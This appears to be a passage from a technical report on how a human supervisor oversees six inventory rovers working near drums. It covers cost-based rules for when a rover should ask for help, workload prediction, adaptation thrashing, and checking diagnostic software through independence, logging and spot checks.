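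With one robot model, asking for help at random moments raised average success from 62.8 to 65.5 per cent, while asking equally often at moments the system chose raised it to 72 per cent. But the system asked at 49 per cent of decision points, and the expert was another trained program that answered immediately. No supervisor could answer six rovers that often. The highest target was also only 80 per cent, far too low for work near drums. Liu and colleagues add each correction to the robot's stored examples, which changes its behaviour, so they must recalibrate after every update.

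None of these methods takes into account how busy the supervisor is. Pathak and Krishna do this with costs. In their example, a correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one costs 11 in total, and a question costs 3. The person gives the right cause 80 per cent of the time, a useless answer 15 per cent and a wrong cause 5 per cent. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

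act: 11 − 10p

ask: 6 − 1.5p

If the penalty is 3 units for a question and 10 units more for a mistake than for a correct repair, the robot should ask when p, its probability of being right, is below about 0.59. If the penalty for a question rises to 6 because the supervisor is busy, it should ask only when p is below 0.24. If a question carries a penalty of 3 but a mistake carries 100 more than a correct repair, it should ask unless p is above 0.91. A rover in an empty aisle might therefore try a repair while the supervisor is busy, but one beside a drum should wait for her.

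The models that Pathak and Krishna tested didn't follow this rule. Several asked every time, whatever a question cost. Engineers should therefore put the measured accuracy and the costs into a separate program that decides when to ask. One model's accuracy after asking also fell from 79 to 54 per cent when the scripted "person" described what had happened instead of naming a cause from the list. The store's display should therefore let the supervisor pick a cause from the rover's own list or say that none fits.

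### Adjusting to the supervisor's workload

Software that predicts a rise in the supervisor's workload can hold back routine requests, shorten messages or let the rovers make more decisions by themselves. According to Giolando and Adams, most earlier methods predicted workload no more than about five seconds ahead, which may not leave enough time to make such changes.

The right kind of help depends on which part of the workload is rising. If the supervisor's eyes are fully occupied but she isn't listening to anything, the system can read a message aloud. Giolando and Adams therefore predicted the parts separately as well as together. When the network used the past four minutes of the same part, its predictions for two minutes ahead had a correlation with the reference values of 0.54 for visual workload and 0.59 for auditory workload. Both are only just above the minimum of 0.5 that they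 accept. They tested only the predictions and didn't use them to change any robot's behaviour.

Software that reacts to workload after it has risen can cause "adaptation thrashing", especially if messages are delayed. Suppose the software holds back routine requests when the workload score passes 60 and releases them when it drops below 60. The score falls, the held requests all arrive at once, and the score rises again. The supervisor then gets the requests in bursts, which may be worse than the original load. Engineers can reduce this by releasing requests one at a time, and only after the score has stayed below, say, 45 for several minutes.

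A change the supervisor didn't expect can do more harm than the workload it was meant to reduce. Suppose the software lets all six rovers choose their own detours because she is overloaded. That is when she is least likely to notice the message about the change, so she may send rover 2 into an aisle that rover 5 has just chosen. She also has to learn how each rover behaves in both modes and remember which mode it is in.

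This conflicts with the rule that only a named person may increase a rover's independence. The store can keep the rule if the supervisor approves a short list of changes before the shift and the display shows which are active. The software should start with changes that don't affect the rovers' movements, such as delaying a routine battery report. It should never hide a safety alarm or a change of mode, however busy she is. If none of this is enough, the rovers can stop in safe places. They would lose readings, but she wouldn't have to understand anything new.

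### Depending on the second machine

A supervisor who uses software because she can't work out what a rover is doing often can't check the software's conclusion either. She would have the same problem with another program that checked that conclusion. Independence, logging and spot checks make it safer to depend on the software, but each has limits.

Independence means that the rover and the software that checks it don't fail for the same reason. If each misses one dangerous situation in 100 and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same situation once in 10,000. But if half of the rover's misses come from a dirty scanner that the checking software also uses, both miss the same situation about once in 200. The checking software should therefore use other sensors, such as motor current or a fixed camera in the aisle, and preferably come from a different team. This doesn't help if both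 teams rely on the same outdated map of the drums, or if neither anticipated a particular fault.

A log should record the software's version, the data it used, the causes it considered, its conclusion and what the supervisor did. After an accident, engineers can use the log to find out whether the data, the software or the supervisor's response was at fault. A log can also reveal slow changes. In Crandall and colleagues' study, a record of search times would have shown that people had become faster and that the model needed new measurements. But a log usually helps only afterwards, and it can't contain anything the sensors failed to detect.

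For a spot check, the supervisor makes her own diagnosis before she sees the software's, which also gives her practice. She should include some cases in which the software raised no alarm, because any missed fault will be among those, but random checks will hardly ever find one. The detector in the earlier example misses one fault in every 100,000 checks. To measure what share of faults it misses, engineers have to plant some. Even if it catches 300 planted faults in a row, it could still be missing up to 1 per cent of faults, at 95 per cent confidence. As with simulator practice, the test covers only faults that somebody has thought of.

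Some cases are too complicated for the supervisor to diagnose during a shift. An engineer with more data and time can check a sample of them later. This shows how often the software is right in such cases, but not whether it is right about the rover she is supervising now.

The site should therefore apply the same rule to the software as to the rovers, which may make themselves more cautious without permission but not bolder. The software may stop a rover or send a help request based on its own conclusions, because a mistake usually causes only a delay. If it concludes that a halted rover next to a drum is healthy and can drive on, the supervisor should get evidence she can judge herself, such as a clear camera picture, before letting the rover move. If she can't get any, the rover stays where it is until an engineer has looked at the data.
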